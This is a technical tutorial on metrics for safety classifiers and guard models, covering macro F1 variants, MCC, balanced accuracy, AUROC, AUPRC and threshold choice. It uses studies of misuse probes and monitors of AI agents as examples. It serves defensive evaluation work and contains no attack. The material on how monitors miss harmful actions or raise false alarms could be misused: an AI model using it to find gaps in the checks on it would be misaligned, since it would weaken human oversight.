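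Some labels are so rare that a small test set has no examples of them. If the classifier also never applies such a label, the label's F1 is 0/0. Opitz and Burst (2019), in *Macro F1 and Macro F1*, set F1 to 0 in such cases, while Chicco and Jurman suggest 1. With six labels, choosing 1 instead of 0 for one label raises macro F1 by about 17 points.

### Two formulas with the same name

Researchers use the name "macro F1" for two different calculations. Opitz and Burst call them "averaged F1" and "F1 of averages".

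- Averaged F1 is the metric described so far: compute F1 for each class, then take the mean.
- F1 of averages takes the mean of the classes' precisions and the mean of their recalls, then computes the harmonic mean of those two numbers: 2 × macro precision × macro recall / (macro precision + macro recall).

Heidelberg University's *Macro F1 and macro F1* describes how the difference was noticed in a paper whose macro F1 was clearly higher than the mean of the 18 class F1 scores in the same table. That paper had used F1 of averages. Both versions are in use. The scikit-learn library computes averaged F1, while *Metrics for Multi-Class Classification* (2020), an introductory overview, defines macro F1 as the harmonic mean of macro precision and macro recall. *A critical analysis of metrics used for measuring progress in artificial intelligence* (2020) also mentions inconsistent definitions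 of multi-class F1.

For A, both formulas give 0.798. For B, macro precision is (0.231 + 0.999) / 2 = 0.615 and macro recall is 0.935, so F1 of averages is 0.742, while averaged F1 is 0.676. B scores higher on F1 of averages because the safe class raises both means before they are combined, and only then does B's high recall on harmful messages make up for its low precision on them.

Opitz and Burst proved that F1 of averages is never lower than averaged F1. The two are equal only if precision equals recall in every class, and the gap can approach 0.5. In their extreme example, a classifier gets 100 cases of each of two classes right and labels 10,000 cases of class b as class a. Class a then has a recall of 1 and a precision of about 0.01, and class b has the reverse. Both classes have an F1 of about 0.02, so averaged F1 is also about 0.02. But macro precision and macro recall are both about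 0.505, so F1 of averages is about 0.505 too. If the classifier instead splits the 10,000 mistakes evenly between the classes, both formulas give about 0.02.

Such lopsided errors are likely when data are imbalanced. In a simulation where the two classes made up 95% and 5% of the data, random guessing scored at most about 0.41 on averaged F1 and 0.56 on F1 of averages.

The choice of formula can also reverse a ranking. Suppose B still caught 90 harmful messages but raised 120 false alarms instead of 300. Its averaged F1 would be 0.787, just below A's 0.798, but its F1 of averages would be 0.813, just above A's. Opitz and Burst recommend averaged F1 and ask researchers at least to say which formula they used. This is good advice, because people can otherwise tune a system for the wrong formula. Opitz quotes a team in a 2023 shared task that tuned its system with one formula and learned later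 that the organisers ranked entries by the other.

### Five properties a metric can have

Opitz's 2024 paper goes further and asks what people expect from a "macro" metric in the first place. He turns those expectations into five properties:

- **Monotonicity:** another correct label never lowers the score, and another error never raises it.
- **Class sensitivity:** the effect of a right or wrong label can depend on the class.
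- **Class decomposability:** the score is an unweighted mean of one score per class.
- **Prevalence invariance:** the score stays the same if the class sizes change while the classifier treats each class as before.
- **Chance correction:** the score that guessing can reach has a known upper limit, which depends on nothing except the number of classes.

| | Monotonic | Class-sensitive | Mean over classes | Prevalence-invariant | Chance-corrected |
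|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy (micro F1) | yes | no | no | no | no |
| Balanced accuracy | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Macro F1 (averaged F1) | yes | yes | yes | no | yes |
| F1 of averages | yes | yes | no | no | yes |
| Weighted F1 | no | yes | no | no | no |
| Cohen's kappa | no | yes | no | no | yes |
| MCC | no | yes | no | no | yes |

Only balanced accuracy has all five. It also has a simple interpretation as the probability that the classifier correctly labels a case drawn at random from a randomly chosen class.

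Macro F1 corrects for chance less strictly than balanced accuracy does. With two classes, guessing gives a macro F1 of at most 0.5, but it can score well below that. In the running example, flagging messages by coin toss gives a macro F1 of 0.34 and always answering "safe" gives 0.497, although neither method looks at the message. Both methods have a balanced accuracy of 0.5.

The "no" for MCC under monotonicity applies only to tasks with more than two classes, so it matters less for safety work than it might seem. In Opitz's three-class example, adding ten wrong labels raises MCC from 0 to 0.07. With two classes, differentiating the formula shows that an extra error never increases MCC. The objection does matter for a classifier that sorts text into, say, safe, controversial and unsafe.

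Having all five properties does not automatically make a metric the right choice either, because an operator may not want all of them. For example, prevalence invariance is useful for measuring the classifier itself but is a drawback when measuring how a review team will experience it, because the number of false alarms depends on how much harmless traffic there is.

Opitz then read 42 overview papers from recent classification tasks in SemEval, the series of competitions that included OffensEval. Only 23.8% gave a formula for their metric. He found a sensible argument for the choice of metric in 10.9%, a weak one in 14.3%, and no argument or a stock phrase such as "as is standard" in 73.8%. (No whole number of papers out of 42 makes 10.9%; five would be 11.9%, which would also bring the total to 100%.) His examples of typical comments include the OffensEval line about strong imbalance, which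 is true but does not explain why macro F1 would be a better choice for imbalanced data than balanced accuracy or MCC.

Opitz also rescored the entries to a 2017 competition on whether tweets were positive, negative or neutral. The organisers had ranked teams by macro recall and named two joint winners, both with 68.1%. One winner had recall of 87.8% for one class and 51.4% for another. The fifth-placed team had the highest accuracy of the top eight and recall between 64% and 70% for every class. Someone who needed dependable results on all three classes could reasonably have picked that system. The first-listed winner has 555 citations and the fifth-placed team has 23, which Opitz treats as a very rough hint that rankings affect which work other researchers notice.

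### How many false alarms one miss is worth

The metrics rank A and B differently because each one weights misses against false alarms differently, whether or not the person who chose it had a particular weighting in mind. B is the better choice only if one miss is worse than about 8.7 false alarms.

One false alarm cancels out one catch under accuracy, while under balanced accuracy the number needed is the number of harmless cases divided by the number of harmful ones. Here, one more catch raises recall by 1/100 and one more false alarm raises FPR by 1/9,900, so 99 false alarms cancel out one catch. Because 99 is far above 8.7, B easily scores higher.

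Under harmful-class F1, the number of extra false alarms that one more caught harmful message can offset depends on the score. The formula weights misses and false alarms equally, but catching a previously missed message also adds a true positive, so this rate is 2/F1 − 1. At A's score of 0.60 the rate is 2.3, so A's F1 would improve if it caught one more harmful message and raised two more false alarms, but not if it raised three. Macro F1 has almost the same rate because the safe-class F1 hardly changes, and so does MCC near A. All three rates are well below 8.7 in this region, so A scores higher on all three metrics.

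Under balanced accuracy, the number of false positives that count as much as one false negative equals the ratio of negatives to positives in the test set. This rate was 2.6 for the first OffensEval test set, which had 620 inoffensive tweets and 240 offensive ones, and it would be 1,999 on traffic with 0.05% harmful messages. A team that knows how harmful a false negative is relative to a false positive should apply its own rate to the confusion matrix. The general-purpose metrics are for teams that don't know this, or for papers whose readers will have different rates.

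### The dispute over MCC

Chicco and Jurman recommend that all scientific communities prefer the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) to accuracy and F1 in two-class tasks. MCC uses all four cells of the confusion matrix and is high only if the classifier does well on both classes. Swapping the positive and negative classes changes F1 but not MCC. For example, classifier A's F1 rises from 0.60 to 0.996 when "safe" is the positive class.

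Their most striking example is a test with 91 sick patients and 9 healthy ones. The classifier labels 90 of the sick patients and all 9 healthy ones as sick. F1 is 0.95, accuracy is 0.90, and MCC is −0.03, so F1 is badly misleading here. But the positive class is the common one, unlike in the usual safety task. In their example with 11 sick patients and 89 healthy ones, a classifier that finds only two of the sick patients scores poorly on both F1 (0.29) and MCC (0.31).

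The argument does apply to safety benchmarks in which half or more of the prompts are harmful. In Chicco and Jurman's balanced example, the classifier correctly identifies 47 of 50 positives but only 5 of 50 negatives. Its MCC is 0.07, close to guessing, while its F1 is 0.66. Flagging everything on any balanced test set gives an F1 of 0.67, so a guard model that scores 0.70 there may have learned very little, which MCC or balanced accuracy would make obvious.

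When harm is rare, the choice between MCC and F1 matters much less. Chicco and Jurman show that as true negatives grow without limit, MCC approaches TP / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)), the geometric mean of precision and recall. F1 is the harmonic mean of the same two numbers. The geometric mean is 0.600 for A and 0.456 for B, close to their MCCs of 0.596 and 0.447.

F1 and MCC can still rank classifiers differently, because F1's harmonic mean drops more when precision and recall are far apart. A third classifier that caught 40 of the harmful messages with 60 false alarms would have an F1 of 0.40, above B's 0.37, but an MCC of 0.39, below B's 0.45. Few operators would prefer it to B, which catches more than twice as many harmful messages, so MCC gives the better ranking in this case.

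#### Against balanced accuracy

Chicco, Tötsch and Jurman (2021), in *The Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) is more reliable than balanced accuracy*, take on the other main rival. They derive a formula that connects the two metrics:

MCC = √(φ(1 − φ) / (β(1 − β))) × (recall − FPR)

Here φ is prevalence and β is the share of cases that the classifier flags. The last factor, recall − FPR, is balanced accuracy rescaled so that guessing scores 0. A flags 1% of messages and 1% are harmful, so the square root is 1 and A's MCC is 0.60 − 0.004. B flags 3.9%, almost four times the share that is harmful, so the square root is 0.51 and B's recall − FPR of 0.87 becomes an MCC of 0.45.

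Balanced accuracy has no such correction. *The MCC-F1 curve* (2020) points out that it can be high even when precision is low. Chicco and colleagues found confusion matrices with an MCC of 0.2 and a balanced accuracy of 0.9. In the running example, a classifier with a recall of 90% and an FPR of 10% has a balanced accuracy of 0.90, although eleven out of twelve of its flags are false.

Yet the same paper contains the best argument for balanced accuracy. MCC depends on prevalence, so it describes a classifier's performance on a particular data set, and the prevalence of a test set is often arbitrary. Chicco and colleagues concede that if the test set's prevalence does not match that of the population of interest, it might be best to ignore MCC altogether. *Asymptotic Properties of Matthews Correlation Coefficient* (2024) also identifies this dependence as an obstacle to comparing results across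 data sets. The concession applies to much of the field, because few safety benchmarks have as low a share of harmful content as real traffic. Macro F1 and harmful-class F1 also depend on prevalence, so they have the same problem.

Opitz adds that MCC is hard to interpret. Its denominator includes the probability that the classifier gives two random cases the same label, and it is not obvious why a measure of quality should include that. He finds kappa slightly easier to interpret, since its denominator is the greatest possible improvement over chance. Chicco and Jurman left kappa out of their comparison, citing its sensitivity to how many cases fall in each class and how many the classifier flags. There is seldom a reason to report both MCC and kappa for a two-class safety task, because they always have the same sign and kappa is never further from zero than MCC.

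Researchers have not reached a consensus. *Evaluating Supervised Machine Learning Models* (2026) still reports that many regard MCC as particularly informative for imbalanced data. *TRIAGE*, a 2026 review of how to assess clinical AI models, also recommends MCC but notes that researchers have no universally agreed standard. In *The Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) should replace the ROC AUC*, Chicco and Jurman (2023) have since extended their claim for MCC to AUROC, which measures how well a classifier ranks cases before anyone sets a threshold.

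#### In favour of plain harmful-class F1

For a two-class task with rare harm, the F1 of the harmful class is a good alternative to macro F1. Macro F1 averages it with the F1 of the benign class, which is usually close to 1 when harm is rare, so differences in macro F1 mostly reflect the harmful class. Harmful-class F1 also combines precision and recall, which an operator can relate to reviewers' workload and the risk of missing harm. For example, B's precision of 0.23 means that a reviewer opens about four flagged messages to find one harmful one.

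F1 on the harmful class ignores true negatives. This matters on balanced or mostly harmful test sets, where flagging everything scores well, but it matters little at a prevalence of 1%, where flagging everything gives an F1 of 0.02. A more serious objection is that very different classifiers can have the same F1. A classifier with precision and recall of 0.60 each has an F1 of 0.60, and so does one with a precision of 0.45 and a recall of 0.90. Reporting precision and recall next to F1 takes one line and shows the difference.

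Chicco and colleagues acknowledge that no single number can be as informative as the complete confusion matrix. Opitz recommends reporting more than one number, including recall for each class when there are few classes. With two classes, the four counts in the confusion matrix take up little more space than a macro F1 score and let readers compute whichever metric they prefer.

### Matching the metric to the question

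| Question | Metric |
|---|---|
| What share of harmful messages does the classifier catch? | Recall |
| What share of its flags are worth a reviewer's time? | Precision |
| How good is it at finding rare harm, in one number? | Harmful-class F1, with precision and recall beside it |
| How often would it be right if harmful and harmless messages were equally common? | Balanced accuracy |
| How closely do its labels follow the true ones, at the prevalence of this test set? | MCC |
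| Does it do well on every category, including small ones? | Macro F1 (averaged F1), with the F1 and number of cases for each category |
| How well does it do over all labels pooled, when a text can carry several? | Micro F1 |
| What share of all messages does it label correctly? | Accuracy, next to the accuracy of always answering "safe" |
| Which of two classifiers does less damage, if the harm from each kind of error is known? | Misses and false alarms, each multiplied by its own weight |
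| How well does it rank messages before anyone sets a threshold? | AUROC or AUPRC, which cover all thresholds at once |

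## Choosing a threshold, and metrics that do not depend on one

Many classifiers give each message a score, and somebody has to choose the threshold. Moving the threshold changes all four counts in the confusion matrix, and so every metric calculated from them, without changing the model. Classifiers A and B in the running example could be the same model, with a high threshold for A and a lower one for B.

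### Setting the threshold from the cost of errors

Going from A's threshold to B's is worthwhile only if a miss is more than about 8.7 times as bad as a false alarm. This ratio corresponds to a 10.3% chance of harm, which is the average for messages that score between the two thresholds, since 30 of the 290 extra messages that B flags are harmful.

Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, derived the general rule. Let p be the probability that a message is harmful, c_FP the cost of a false alarm and c_FN the cost of a miss. Flagging the message has an expected cost of (1 − p) × c_FP, and letting it pass has an expected cost of p × c_FN. Flagging is therefore the better choice, or equally good, when

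p ≥ c_FP / (c_FP + c_FN)

If a miss is as bad as nine false alarms, the threshold is 0.1. If it is as bad as 99, the threshold is 0.01, and the system should flag even some messages that are almost certainly harmless. Elkan's example is a large credit card payment, which a bank can reasonably refuse even if it is probably legitimate.

The formula assumes, sometimes wrongly, that correct decisions cost nothing. A reviewer who spends a minute on a false alarm also spends a minute on a correct flag. If every flag costs the same and a miss costs nine times as much, the threshold is 1/9, or about 0.11, instead of 0.1. The difference is small here, but Elkan shows that people easily make mistakes in tables of costs. The table supplied with a well-known data set of German loan applicants gave a cost of 1 for refusing a good customer and 0 for refusing a bad one. Refusing a loan has the same effect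 on the bank's cash in both cases, so the two costs should be equal.

The rule also needs calibrated probabilities, which means that about 10% of the messages scored 0.1 must really be harmful. Many classifiers rank messages well without being calibrated. Elkan describes this problem in naive Bayes classifiers, whose probabilities are usually too extreme, and advises finding the threshold by experiment. For a safety classifier, this means trying many thresholds on labelled messages and keeping the one with the lowest total cost. The average cost per message is

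prevalence × c_FN × miss rate + (1 − prevalence) × c_FP × FPR

Dmochowski, Sajda and Parra (2010) point out that the best classifier depends only on the ratio of prevalence × c_FN to (1 − prevalence) × c_FP. The same threshold can therefore suit both a rare, disastrous harm and a more common, milder one.

### The threshold that maximises F1

Teams that don't know how bad each type of error is often choose the threshold with the highest F1. F1 is twice the number of true positives divided by the sum of the number of flagged messages and the number of harmful messages. Flagging one more message with probability p of being harmful adds 2p to the numerator on average and 1 to the denominator, so F1 rises only if 2p is greater than the current F1. *Thresholding Classifiers to Maximize F1 Score* (Lipton, Elkan and Naryanaswamy, 2014) proves that with calibrated scores, the threshold that maximizes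 F1 is half of the highest F1 the classifier can reach. *An interpretable alternative to the F1 measure* (2023) derives the same result with calculus. Since F1 is at most 1, this threshold is never above 0.5.

This rule does not take into account how much harm each type of error does. For a model whose highest F1 is 0.60, it gives a threshold of 0.30, which amounts to counting one miss as 2.3 false alarms. For a better model whose highest F1 is 0.90, the threshold is 0.45 and a miss counts as 1.2 false alarms. A team that tunes for F1 therefore gives misses less weight as its model improves, although a missed message does just as much harm as before.

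The decision about one message also depends on the rest of the batch. In an example from Lipton and colleagues, an item with a 10% chance of being positive is classified as positive if it has the highest probability in its batch. In a large batch where every other item has a 50% chance, the best threshold is about one third, so the same item is classified as negative.

Under this rule, a classifier that has learned nothing and gives every message the same score maximises its F1 by flagging everything. In the running example, flagging everything gives an F1 of only 0.02, but flagging nothing gives 0.

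Lipton and colleagues warn that macro F1 can hide this behaviour when there are many labels. They studied the tagging of medical articles with 26,853 subject terms. If a classifier lacks the information to recognise a rare term, tuning for macro F1 makes it predict that term frequently. Tuned the same way, a toxicity classifier that cannot recognise threats could label every comment a threat.

### How AUROC and AUPRC work

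A paper's readers may weigh false positives and false negatives differently than its authors do, so researchers often report metrics that cover all thresholds. The two most common are areas under curves.

To draw a receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve, a researcher starts with a threshold so high that the classifier flags nothing, then lowers it step by step and plots recall against FPR. The curve ends where the classifier flags everything and both rates are 1. AUROC, the area under this curve, equals the probability that a random harmful message scores higher than a random harmless one. A classifier that assigns scores at random gets half of these comparisons right, so its AUROC is 0.5.

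A precision-recall curve uses the same thresholds but plots precision against recall, and the area under it is AUPRC. If a classifier flags messages at random, its precision is about equal to the prevalence, no matter how many it flags. A random classifier's AUPRC is therefore about 0.01 in the running example and about 0.5 on a balanced test set.

Both metrics are easy to calculate by hand for six messages:

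| Score | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True label | harmful | harmless | harmful | harmless | harmless | harmless |

There are eight pairs of one harmful and one harmless message. The harmful message at 0.9 scores higher than all four harmless ones, and the one at 0.4 scores higher than three, so AUROC is 7/8, or 0.875. A common way to estimate AUPRC is to average the precision at each harmful message's score. The precision is 1/1 at 0.9 and 2/3 at 0.4, which gives an AUPRC of 0.83.

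If every harmless message appeared ten times, AUROC would stay at 0.875 because the same share of pairs would be in the right order. But ten harmless messages would now rank above the second harmful one, so precision at that message would drop to 2/12 and AUPRC to 0.58.

AUPRC values from data sets with different prevalence are therefore hard to compare. Yeats and colleagues, who trained probes to detect faulty tool calls, divide AUPRC by prevalence so that a random detector always scores 1. The highest possible score still varies between models, because a perfect detector scores 1 divided by the prevalence. One of their 70-billion-parameter models got 15.2% of its tool calls wrong and another got 8.8% wrong, so the highest possible scores are 6.6 and 11.4. On this metric, probes scored about two points higher on large models than on small ones. Part of that difference may be due only to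 the larger models making fewer errors, although the probes' AUROC was also about 0.06 higher on the larger models.

### The dispute over precision-recall curves

Saito and Rehmsmeier (2015), in *The Precision-Recall Plot Is More Informative than the ROC Plot*, argue that ROC plots can mislead readers when data are imbalanced, because readers intuitively misinterpret specificity (1 − FPR). B's specificity of 97% sounds excellent, and its point on an ROC plot is close to the top left corner, where a perfect classifier would be. Yet 77% of B's flags are false alarms. A precision-recall plot makes this obvious because precision is one of its axes.

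Many researchers now follow a broader rule, that AUPRC is better than AUROC whenever classes are imbalanced. McDermott et al. (2024) reject this as a general rule in *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance*. They found 424 papers that make or refer to some version of the claim, and report that researchers often state it without a citation, attribute it to papers that don't argue for it, or stretch it far beyond the original argument.

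AUROC and AUPRC weight ranking mistakes differently. Suppose a harmless message ranks just above a harmful one, and a better model swaps them. AUROC rises by the same small amount wherever the pair is in the ranking, but AUPRC rises much more if the pair is near the top. With 100 harmful messages, swapping the two highest-scoring messages raises AUPRC by 0.005, while swapping the messages at ranks 300 and 301, with 80 harmful messages above them, raises it by about 0.000009.

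AUPRC is therefore a good choice for a team that reviews only the highest-scoring messages, but a worse one for a team that has to catch nearly all harmful messages, because the difficult ones rank lower. McDermott et al. also warn that AUPRC can favour groups with more positive cases. If one group of users sends a larger share of harmful messages, those messages will tend to fill the top of the ranking, and fixing errors for that group will raise AUPRC the most.

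Saito and Rehmsmeier are right that a low FPR can hide poor precision. This is a reason to look at precision, but not to prefer AUPRC in every imbalanced task. A weakness of both AUROC and AUPRC is that they include thresholds nobody would use. Joining the points for A and B to the corners of the ROC plot with straight lines gives an area of 0.94. About 98% of that area lies to the right of B, where the classifier would raise more than 300 false alarms.

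This matters most when the ROC curves of two classifiers cross, so that each is better in part of the range. *Cost Curves* (2006), a paper on comparing classifiers by their costs, quotes an earlier argument that a summary over all possible costs is "worthless" if an operator knows which side of the crossing its own costs fall on.

### An AUROC of 0.98 beside a macro F1 of 0.46

*A benchmark for toxic comment classification on Civil Comments dataset* (Duchêne, Jamet and colleagues, 2023) compared 16 classifiers on six labels, including toxicity, insult and threat. The models are now old, but the results clearly show how far AUROC and F1 can diverge. The classifier with the highest AUROC (0.982), a version of the language model RoBERTa, had a macro F1 of 0.465. With all labels pooled, its recall was 0.88 and its precision was 0.40.

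These numbers are compatible because positives are rare. Each comment can have any of the six labels, and only about 2.6% of comment-label pairs in the full data set are positive. At that prevalence, a false positive rate of about 3.5% hardly lowers AUROC but is enough to bring precision down to 0.40. It produces more than one false alarm for every label that truly applies.

The threshold also contributed to the low F1. Duchêne and colleagues used 0.5 for every label. They had removed 90% of the unlabeled comments from the training data but kept them all in the test data, so positives were much more common in training than in testing. If the scores were calibrated to the training data, a score of 0.5 would correspond to a probability of roughly 9% on the test data. That threshold is sensible if a miss is about ten times as bad as a false alarm, but it is too low for a good F1.

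Two other versions of RoBERTa show how much the threshold matters. One used ordinary training and the other gave positive examples extra weight. Their AUROCs were almost the same, 0.9813 and 0.9809, so they ranked comments about equally well, but their macro F1 scores were 0.475 and 0.354. The extra weight probably raised that model's predicted probabilities, putting more harmless comments above the 0.5 threshold.

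The ranking of the 16 classifiers also depends on the metric. ResNet44, a type of network originally built for images, had the highest micro F1 (0.596) but came thirteenth on AUROC. An operator can't tell from either ranking which classifier would be best after its thresholds are tuned. To find out, the researchers would have had to choose a threshold for each classifier and label on separate data, then compare the results.

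### Metrics tied to an operating point

An operating point is a classifier's recall and FPR at a particular threshold. An operator who knows roughly which operating points are acceptable can compare classifiers at those points.

**Recall at a fixed FPR** is useful when the operator can accept only a limited number of false alarms. In the running example, an FPR of 1% means 99 false alarms, and the metric is the share of the 100 harmful messages that the classifier catches at that rate.

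**FPR at a fixed recall** is useful when the operator must catch a certain share of the harm. Yeats and colleagues report it for their probes, which detect faulty tool calls. To catch 90% of the faulty calls, the probes had to flag about 34% of correct calls on average on 70-billion-parameter models, and 50–60% on models with about 8 billion parameters. Even so, AUROC was above 0.80 at most layers of most models, and Yeats and colleagues conclude that probing is an effective way to catch errors.

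Suppose an agent built on one of the large models makes 10,000 tool calls and 1,000 are wrong. At 90% recall, the probe catches 900 faulty calls and flags 3,060 correct ones, so almost 40% of all calls need checking. This may be acceptable if the check is automatic and takes little compute, but it would be hard to justify if a person had to do it. Even a much higher AUROC does not guarantee a low FPR at 90% recall. For one of the smaller models, the probes had AUROCs between 0.90 and 0.95 and still flagged 15–35% of correct calls.

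**Partial AUROC** covers a range of operating points instead of one. It is the area under the ROC curve up to a chosen FPR, usually rescaled to make it easier to read. Alfano and colleagues use an upper limit of 10% and the formula

partial AUROC = ½ × (1 + (A − α²/2) / (α − α²/2))

where α is the upper limit (0.1) and A is the area under the curve up to that limit. A random classifier scores 0.5 and a perfect one scores 1, as with the full AUROC. The average recall over the range is A/α, so a partial AUROC of 0.88 means that the classifier catches about 78% of harmful cases on average at FPRs between 0 and 10%.

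Partial and full AUROC can disagree about which classifier is best. Alfano and colleagues tested their Iris Cyber Probe, which detects misuse for cyberattacks, on 1,000 harmful and 750 harmless requests. The probe had a higher full AUROC (0.962) than three language models prompted to do the same job (0.948 to 0.957), but a lower partial AUROC (0.867, against 0.877 to 0.893). The margins are small, but an operator who would never accept an FPR above 10% has no reason to prefer the probe for its higher full AUROC.

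### The Iris Cyber Probe at a fixed threshold

The researchers' main test used recorded conversations between users and AI agents, called traces, with a separate label for each chunk, such as one request or one action. They set each classifier's threshold so that it flagged at most 5% of the harmless traces in a validation set, which is labelled data used for neither training nor testing. They applied the limit to whole traces rather than chunks because one false flag can interrupt a harmless session.

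The headline result is that the probe caught 93.1% of harmful chunks in the test set, while the language model Kimi K3 caught 72.7%. The probe flagged 5.44% of harmless test traces, slightly above the 5% limit. However, the 93.1% is a share of chunks and the 5.44% is a share of traces, so they don't describe the same operating point. The complete results are:

| | Iris Cyber Probe | Kimi K3 |
|---|---|---|
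| Harmful chunks caught | 93.1% | 72.7% |
| Harmless chunks flagged | 10.83% | 7.21% |
| Harmful traces caught | 94.1% | 92.6% |
| Harmless traces flagged | 5.44% | 5.85% |

The two perform almost equally on whole traces at this threshold. The probe is much better at finding the harmful part of a trace, though some of that advantage comes from flagging more chunks overall. Partial AUROC, which compares the two over the same range of FPRs, is still clearly higher for the probe on chunks (0.884 versus 0.781).

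Most of the probe's false alarms on chunks occurred in traces that also contained real harm. It flagged 21.0% of the harmless chunks in those traces, but only 0.80% of the chunks in entirely harmless ones. The researchers examined the flagged chunks in harmful traces and many seemed to contain harm that the labels had missed, so the true FPR for chunks may be lower than 10.83%. The chunk FPR matters more than the 5.44% figure for a team that blocks single actions. A team that stops the whole session would lose little from an extra flag in a trace that is harmful anyway.

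The result also depends heavily on the false-alarm limit. Lowering it from 5% to 1% of harmless validation traces reduced the Iris probe's recall for harmful chunks from 93.1% to 65.0%. The global attention probe, another design in the same test, caught more harmful chunks than the Iris probe at the 5% limit (95.5%) but fewer at the 1% limit (57.3%).

A limit on the false positive rate (FPR) set on validation data does not always hold on other data. At the thresholds for the 5% limit, the Iris probe flagged 0.56% of 3,217 ordinary coding sessions but 19.3% of the harmless traces from one outside supplier, though the second figure is very uncertain, with a standard error of almost nine points. Comparing recall alone can therefore be misleading, because classifiers set to the same limit in validation may have very different FPRs in testing. On the separate harmful and harmless requests, the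 thresholds for the 1% limit gave the probe a recall of 67.6% and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash 52.7%, but the probe flagged 2.0% of harmless requests and DeepSeek only 0.13%.

### The weighted error of the Gemini probes

A fixed FPR is awkward when some false alarms matter more than others. For their detectors of cyberattack requests, Kramár and colleagues used a weighted error that accounts for this. It combines nine error rates in three groups, with the weights in the table below. "Hard negatives" are harmless security questions that resemble attacks.

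The formula in the paper seems to give each of the nine error rates its own weight. The published results match a slightly different calculation, in which the error rates within each of the three groups are averaged before weighting. For the two best language models in the test, it works like this:

| | Weight | Gemini 2.5 Flash: mean error | × weight | Gemini 2.5 Pro: mean error | × weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
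| False alarms, ordinary traffic | 50 | 0.495% | 24.8 | 0.225% | 11.3 |
| False alarms, hard negatives | 2 | 16.9% | 33.8 | 9.9% | 19.8 |
| Misses | 5 | 11.5% | 57.5 | 19.0% | 94.8 |
| Sum divided by 57 | | | 2.04% | | 2.21% |

Misses contribute half of Flash's weighted error. Ordinary traffic contributes only about a fifth, despite having ten times the weight, because Flash rarely flags ordinary prompts. With the other two weights fixed, Flash beats Pro whenever the weight for misses is above about 3.7. The researchers originally chose 1, which is below that point, and finally chose 5, which is not far above it.

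#### Why the threshold comes from validation data

Each probe needs a threshold, and the researchers chose the one with the lowest weighted error on validation data. Choosing it on the test data would have fitted it to chance features of that data and made the reported errors too low. They also chose ordinary prompts unrelated to coding for the validation set, while those in the test set are all about coding. This is closer to real deployment, where the operator has to set a threshold before seeing the traffic.

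However, only two of the nine error types have validation data: false alarms on short ordinary prompts and misses on short attack prompts. The threshold therefore doesn't depend on the weight for hard negatives or on very long prompts. Omitting the very long prompts had severe consequences for some designs. One probe flagged 1.1% of short ordinary prompts in the test but 82% of very long ones, which gave it a weighted error of 38%. Choosing its threshold on the test data could have hidden much of this failure.

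#### How other weights change the result

With the final weights, the two language models, Flash and Pro, have the lowest errors. The probe that the researchers selected for further experiments has a weighted error of 2.64%. Another of their probes has an error of 2.50%, which is also higher than Flash's and Pro's, although they write that it outperforms all the language models.

With the original weight of 1 for misses, the selected probe beats both language models, at 0.88% against Pro's 0.94%. One reason is that the researchers could choose a new threshold for the probe. Its false alarm rate on short ordinary prompts fell from 0.7% to 0.21%, and its average miss rate rose from 16.5% to 28.7%. The language models only answer yes or no, so their error rates stayed the same under both sets of weights.

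The researchers also tried strict limits on the false alarm rate, but found them confusing because the results jumped when a classifier crossed a limit. A weighted error changes smoothly, but its weights are harder to interpret because they combine the severity of each type of error with class prevalence.

When uncertain cases go to a larger model, the probe needs two thresholds, and only the prompts that score between them are sent on. Sending about 8% of prompts to Flash gave a lower weighted error than using either the probe or Flash alone, although the uncertainty in this result was large.

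### When a guard model answers only yes or no

Many guard models return a label without a score, which gives a single point on the ROC plot. Software will still calculate an AUROC from these labels, but the result equals balanced accuracy. It would be 0.798 for A and 0.935 for B, even if they were the same model at two thresholds.

An operator who can see the probabilities a model assigns to its output can recover a score from them. Chu and colleagues did this for TWGuard and for Llama Guard 3, the model they built it from. Both begin their answer with "safe" or "unsafe". If the first word is "unsafe", the score is the probability of that word. If it is "safe", the score is 1 minus the probability of that word. On a test set with 20% unsafe prompts, where a random classifier would have an AUPRC of about 0.20, Llama Guard 3 had 0.654 and TWGuard 0.970. The additional training therefore made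 the model much better at ranking prompts, which moving the threshold could not have done.

The same method can reveal a change that mostly moves the operating point. Chu and colleagues trained two versions of TWGuard on balanced data, one with extra unsafe prompts written by a language model and one without. The extra prompts lowered the FPR from 1.7% to 0.9% and recall from 97.7% to 96.2%, but AUPRC hardly changed, from 0.952 to 0.950. An operator might have gotten a similar result by raising the threshold of the version trained without them.

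Kang and colleagues compared 19 guard models on recall, FPR and F1. They decided against AUPRC because some commercial services, such as Azure Content Safety and Amazon's Bedrock Guardrail, don't provide a score, and because there is no clear evidence that the word probabilities of other models are calibrated. The first reason is sufficient for a comparison that includes those services. The second is weaker, because AUPRC depends only on the order of the scores, and a model can rank prompts well without being calibrated. Calibration matters when an operator uses the cost formula to set the threshold.

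When only labels are available, recall and FPR can still settle some comparisons. A guard model with higher recall and a lower FPR than another is better, however the operator weighs misses against false alarms. If it has higher recall but also a higher FPR, the operator can estimate how many extra false alarms it would raise for each extra catch, as with A and B, and decide whether that is acceptable.

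Operators can also try to get more than one operating point from such a model. Kramár and colleagues wrote eight alternative prompts for their language model classifiers. The prompts led to different balances between misses and false alarms, but none was better than the original on both. Alfano and colleagues asked language models for a harmfulness score from 0 to 100 instead of a label. The operator can then set a threshold, but not exactly, because many chunks get the same score. At the 1% limit, the Iris probe flagged 38 of the 3,846 harmless validation traces, while Kimi K3 flagged only 23, because lowering its threshold to the next score would have exceeded the limit.

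## Carrying a test score over to real traffic

Once the threshold is fixed, an operator can measure the classifier's recall and false positive rate on a labelled test set. Reviewers will care more about precision, which also depends on what fraction of the traffic is harmful.

### From recall and FPR to precision

Let π be the prevalence, r the recall and f the FPR. Of all messages, a share π × r is harmful and flagged, and a share (1 − π) × f is harmless and flagged. Precision is therefore

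precision = πr / (πr + (1 − π)f)

This is Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability given new evidence, which here is a flag. The arithmetic is easier with odds, because a flag multiplies the odds of harm by r/f. For B, with a recall of 0.90 and an FPR of 3.03%, that factor is 29.7. At a prevalence of 1%, the odds are 1 to 99 before the flag and 29.7 to 99 after it, or about 3 to 10. Precision is therefore about 3/13, or 0.23.

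| Prevalence | 50% | 1% | 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| B: precision | 0.97 | 0.23 | 0.03 |
| B: harmful-class F1 | 0.93 | 0.37 | 0.06 |
| B: macro F1 | 0.93 | 0.68 | 0.52 |
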